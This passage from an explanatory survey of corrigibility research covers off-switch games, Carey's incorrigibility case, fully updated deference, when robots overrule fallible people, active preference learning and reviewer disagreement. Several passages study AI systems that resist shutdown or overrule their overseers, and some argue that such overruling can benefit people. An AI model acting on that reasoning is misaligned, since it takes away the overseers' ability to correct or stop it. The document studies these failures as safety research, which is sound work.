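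|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 75% | 1 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 90% | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| 99% | 1.96 | 1.98 | 1.88 | 1.78 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear and the toddler's judgement is poor, so the car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

A designer can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible. In one set of simulations, extra uncertainty made the robot more willing to wait but eventually less useful, and its usefulness fell more when it had more actions to choose from.

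### When the robot is confident and wrong

The calculation uses the robot's own estimate of p, which can be close to 100% for a bad action if all the candidates share an error. Suppose an action is truly worth −2 but every candidate gives it a value between +1 and +3. The robot calculates that a person who makes no mistakes would always allow the action, so asking isn't worthwhile if it has even a tiny downside. If someone objects, the robot has to treat the objection as a mistake, because every candidate gives the action a positive value.

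Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, works through such a case. One of the robot's possible actions is harmful half the time, with a value of −50. In 10% of robots, a programmer's sign error turns that −50 into +54. So in 5% of cases the robot does harm whatever the person orders. This lowers the average value by 2.5, more than the 2 units that the best outcome can earn. Adding an off switch that the robot may ignore changes nothing. If the programmers hard-code obedience to the switch, the person can achieve an average of 0.9, but the benefit disappears if the robot can avoid situations where the switch works.

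A related objection is the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes it as a response from MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, to CHAI, Stuart Russell's research centre at Berkeley. A system that is unsure what people want can learn by watching them. Once it has learned everything it can, it gains no new information by asking, so it no longer has that reason to defer. A system that foresees this may resist shutdown now so it can finish learning and act on the result.

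Defenders of the approach reply that if the true reward is among the candidates and the system learns correctly, its final confidence is justified and people would be worse off overruling it. On this view, the danger comes from a wrong set of candidates, not from learning. But Neth (2025) points out in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that deference was supposed to protect people when designers can't specify the right reward, and that specifying the right starting beliefs is presumably just as hard.

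The proofs about unlimited feedback show that people's replies may never single out the true reward, even if it is among the candidates. This can happen, for example, when evaluators can't see everything the system did. The system would then remain uncertain no matter what it asked.

### When a fallible person is worth overruling

Neth shows that a small chance of human error can remove an assistant's reason to ask. In the example, an assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90, so Rob is 90% sure she wants it. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking is worth 40.5 if Alice always answers correctly. If her reply is misleading with probability e, asking is worth 40.5 − 41e, which is less than 40 once e exceeds about 1.2%.

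Asking leaves Rob worse off only because deferring means obeying Alice's reply. If Rob could hear the reply and then decide, asking would never be worse than booking at once. But with a 2% error rate, Rob would book no matter what Alice said, so asking would not change the decision.

Overruling people can also serve them better over time. Suppose a person faces the same two options eleven times and orders the better one 80% of the time. A robot that always obeys is right 80% of the time, while one that follows the majority of the eleven orders is right almost 99% of the time. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) proves more generally that a robot with a correct model of the person does at least as well as an obedient one, and better unless the person never errs.

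The results change if the robot's model is wrong. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, a robot that ignored some of the features people cared about disobeyed too often and could do worse than an obedient one. A robot that included irrelevant features obeyed more often than it needed to, but still did better than a simply obedient one. This favours a wide set of candidates over a narrow one. Milli and colleagues also propose a test in which the robot obeys its first ten orders, checks whether its model would have chosen the same actions, and keeps obeying if the match is poor. Carey replies that a robot can pass this test and still fail, because if it can't tell a good action from a similar bad one, it will seem to predict every order perfectly and may then always take the bad one.

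Even a faultless person may lack information that the system has. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an assistant has code that deletes files. The assistant knows whether the code suits the old or the new version of the operating system, but only the user knows which version is installed. Code for the old version is worth 3 on the old version and −1 on the new one. Code for the new version is worth 5 on the new version and −5 on the old one. All four combinations are equally likely.

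If the assistant always asks, the user does best by allowing the code only on the new system, which is worth 1 on average. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. If the assistant can tell the user which code it has, asking every time is worth 2. Always deferring is therefore the better choice with full communication, but Garber and colleagues prove that limited communication can make the assistant defer less.

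Repetition causes other problems. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* describes a robot with two possible actions and 100 rounds. If a person rejects one action and orders a shutdown, the robot gains more by staying on to ask about the other. Letting people answer "wait" as well as "shut down" removes this conflict. The burden of asking also adds up over many rounds, and a household robot that asked before picking up each mug would be useless.

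Conservative rules can also discourage asking. In the +2 or −2 game, a fallible person sometimes allows the bad action, so asking has a worst case of −2e − c, while doing nothing has a worst case of 0. The best-worst-case rule would therefore never ask. The rule that minimises worst-case regret would ask whenever 2e + c is below 1, as would the rule that uses the ordinary average. Neth argues more broadly that decision rules that give extra weight to bad outcomes can lead a system to refuse free information.

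### Building in deference separately

These objections have led several researchers to stop relying on uncertainty alone. Carey recommends a small shutdown module that programmers can verify separately, so that it works even if the rest of the system contains serious errors. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* gives the system five separate goals in strict order of priority, with deference first and the task last. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) notes that the off-switch result assumes a system that already pursues a person's interests, and offers a way to modify any goal so that the system accepts later changes to that goal.

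These proposals address whether a system obeys a correction, but not when it should ask for one. If nobody objects, a system that accepts every correction may still act on a policy chosen arbitrarily from those that fit the feedback equally well.

### Choosing which comparisons to collect

Asking people for more comparisons during training can shrink the candidate set. In the first section's example, comparing A with C would distinguish the two reward models, but repeating the comparison of A with B would not. Active learning chooses the comparisons on which the members of an ensemble disagree most.

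A single model's uncertainty is a poor substitute for disagreement among the candidate models. If every candidate predicts a 50–50 split between two answers, each is as uncertain as possible about the next person's choice, but seeing that choice won't help identify which candidate is right.

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested active learning on human comparisons of summaries. They fine-tuned each member of an ensemble from the same 417-million-parameter language model, giving each a new random last layer and a different sample of the data. The method repeatedly drew 16 comparisons at random and selected the one that seemed most informative, until it had selected 4,096. Selecting comparisons by the ensemble's disagreement was no better than selecting them at random, and the two other active methods they tried were no better either.

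To find out why, Gleave and Irving trained another ensemble on simulated judgements with known choice probabilities. The rank correlation between the members' disagreement and their actual error was at most 0.36. Gleave and Irving suspect that the members were too similar because they came from one pretrained model. Later experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues fit this explanation, since reward models from one pretraining run shared errors. An earlier ensemble method had needed fewer comparisons in about three quarters of the robotics and Atari tasks tested.

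Newer results are mixed. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) found that active selection clearly beat random selection with deep ensembles, but not with dropout, which imitates an ensemble by randomly switching off parts of one network. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) reports that reward models trained with its active method were better at picking the best of eight answers than reward models trained with competing methods.

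In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that active selection had almost no benefit over random selection for policies with up to 7 billion parameters. It didn't consistently produce better policies, and each round took about 20 times as long. They trained the policies with DPO on fresh answers that AI judges compared. Their method selected the prompts on which the policy's answers varied most, then pairs of answers with a large difference in implied reward, so the study didn't test selection based on disagreement among candidate policies.

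Active selection did make some outcomes depend less on the seed. When Oh and colleagues trained Gemma-2B to be harmless using one of the judges, random selection lowered its accuracy on general benchmarks by 9.6 points on average, with a standard deviation of 15.9 points, because some runs collapsed. With active selection, average accuracy hardly changed and the standard deviation was 0.4 points. The differences were much smaller for the stronger base models.

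*ActiveUltraFeedback*, which also used an AI judge, matched or beat earlier methods with as little as a sixth of the data. Its best methods chose pairs for which the reward model predicted a large difference in quality, and they outperformed a method that chose the most uncertain pairs. The best comparisons for training a policy may therefore differ from the best ones for narrowing the candidate set. If every candidate predicts that 95% of people will prefer one answer, the comparison gives a clear training signal but barely separates the candidates.

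### Asking while the system is in use

During use, a system can learn which cases to send to a person by estimating how often it and the person each err on that kind of case. Suppose a model is wrong on 30% of the most difficult fifth of questions and 5% of the rest, or 10% overall. If a reviewer is wrong on 10% of questions of every kind, sending the difficult fifth to the reviewer cuts the overall error rate to 6%. If the reviewer finds the same questions difficult and gets 35% of them wrong, the overall error rate rises to 11%. A reviewer's overall accuracy is therefore not enough to decide which cases to send, and the survey participants who preferred a human expert could not know whether the expert would be more accurate than the model on the difficult cases.

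Reviewers' time also limits how often a system can ask. Gleave and Irving allow five minutes per comparison of summaries, so 100,000 comparisons would take one person more than four years of full-time work. If an assistant had a million conversations a day and sent a fifth of them for review, it would need about 2,100 people working eight-hour days. Haste can lower the quality of reviewers' judgments too. In an earlier project with 60,000 comparisons, the model learned to copy the opening sentences of articles, and the researchers blamed hurried reviewers who had used copying as a quick sign of accuracy. *The Oversight Game* (2025) treats scarce oversight as the main problem and studies when to use it, rather than how to infer what people want.

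Asking a person is especially valuable when mistakes are irreversible. If every unsupervised action has a 1% chance of disaster, the chance of avoiding one is 37% after 100 actions and less than 1% after 500. Benjamin Plaut, Hanlin Zhu and Stuart Russell proved in 2024 that, in general, a learner must either keep asking a mentor at a steady rate or face near-certain catastrophe in the long run. The rate can fall towards zero if the learner can apply what it is told to similar cases and the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn. An assistant that keeps meeting unfamiliar requests might have to keep asking.

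### Why reviewers disagree

Many of the questions that feedback leaves open have no single correct answer, so a reviewer cannot settle them the way they would correct a mistake. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two sets of human comparisons in which several people judged each pair of answers. After setting aside pairs on which people had only slight preferences, they found reviewers disagreed about which answer was better on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. They then examined samples of these disagreements and sorted the causes into ten kinds, more than one of which can apply to the same disagreement.

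| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| The request has more than one reasonable meaning | 20% | 22% |
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Whether the model is able to do the task | 4% | 4% |
| Whether to answer or refuse | 5% | 4% |
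| Which kind of refusal is better | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in the answers | 14% | 24% |

Most disagreements therefore reflected different preferences or different readings of the request. Even the last row includes more than reviewer error, because people can notice the same error and disagree about how serious it is.

Reward models trained in the usual way don't show where people disagree. Zhang and colleagues trained one on the majority's choices in MultiPref. On average, it gave its preferred answer a 79% chance of winning when reviewers agreed and 80% when they disagreed. Training on every individual choice lowered the averages to 67% and 66%, which still didn't distinguish agreement from disagreement. A system that refers questions to people only when its reward models disagree could therefore miss deep divisions among people, because all the models may give the same answer a high chance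 of winning.

Some newer reward models predict a range of judgements for each answer. Zhang and colleagues found that this made it easier to identify pairs of answers on which people disagreed. The model in *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) can also represent several clusters of opinion, and its predictions split into clusters more often when people disagreed more. Such a model could help a developer distinguish a question that needs more feedback from one that needs a decision about whose preference to follow.

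### Whose answer the system receives

Wang and colleagues cite an agreement rate of only about 63% between reviewers of Anthropic's comparisons of helpful and harmless answers. If all the questions were equally difficult and reviewers judged independently, that rate would mean each reviewer sided with the majority about 75% of the time. Treating the other 25% as errors halves the value of asking in the +2 or −2 game, from 1 to about 0.5. A majority vote of three reviewers would raise it to about 0.7, before subtracting the cost of the two extra reviewers. But where reviewers disagree because their preferences differ, a vote overrides the minority's preference rather than correcting errors.

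Suppose 73% of people prefer answer A and 27% prefer B. If the system asks one randomly chosen reviewer each time, users receive B 27% of the time, regardless of their own preference. If a large panel votes, it will nearly always choose A. If the system asks the users, each of them gets the answer they prefer. These three policies use the same population's judgements and differ only in whom the system asks. Liu and colleagues likewise treat the choice of both reviewers and comparisons as part of the design of data collection.

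Users are the natural people to ask about length, format and what they meant by an unclear request. Together, these account for much of the disagreement that Zhang and colleagues found. Asking users works less well when an answer could harm someone else, since a person who wants dangerous instructions would approve them. In those cases, the developer has to choose the reviewers or write the rule they follow, and different reviewers or a different rule could lead to a different answer even if every reviewer works carefully.
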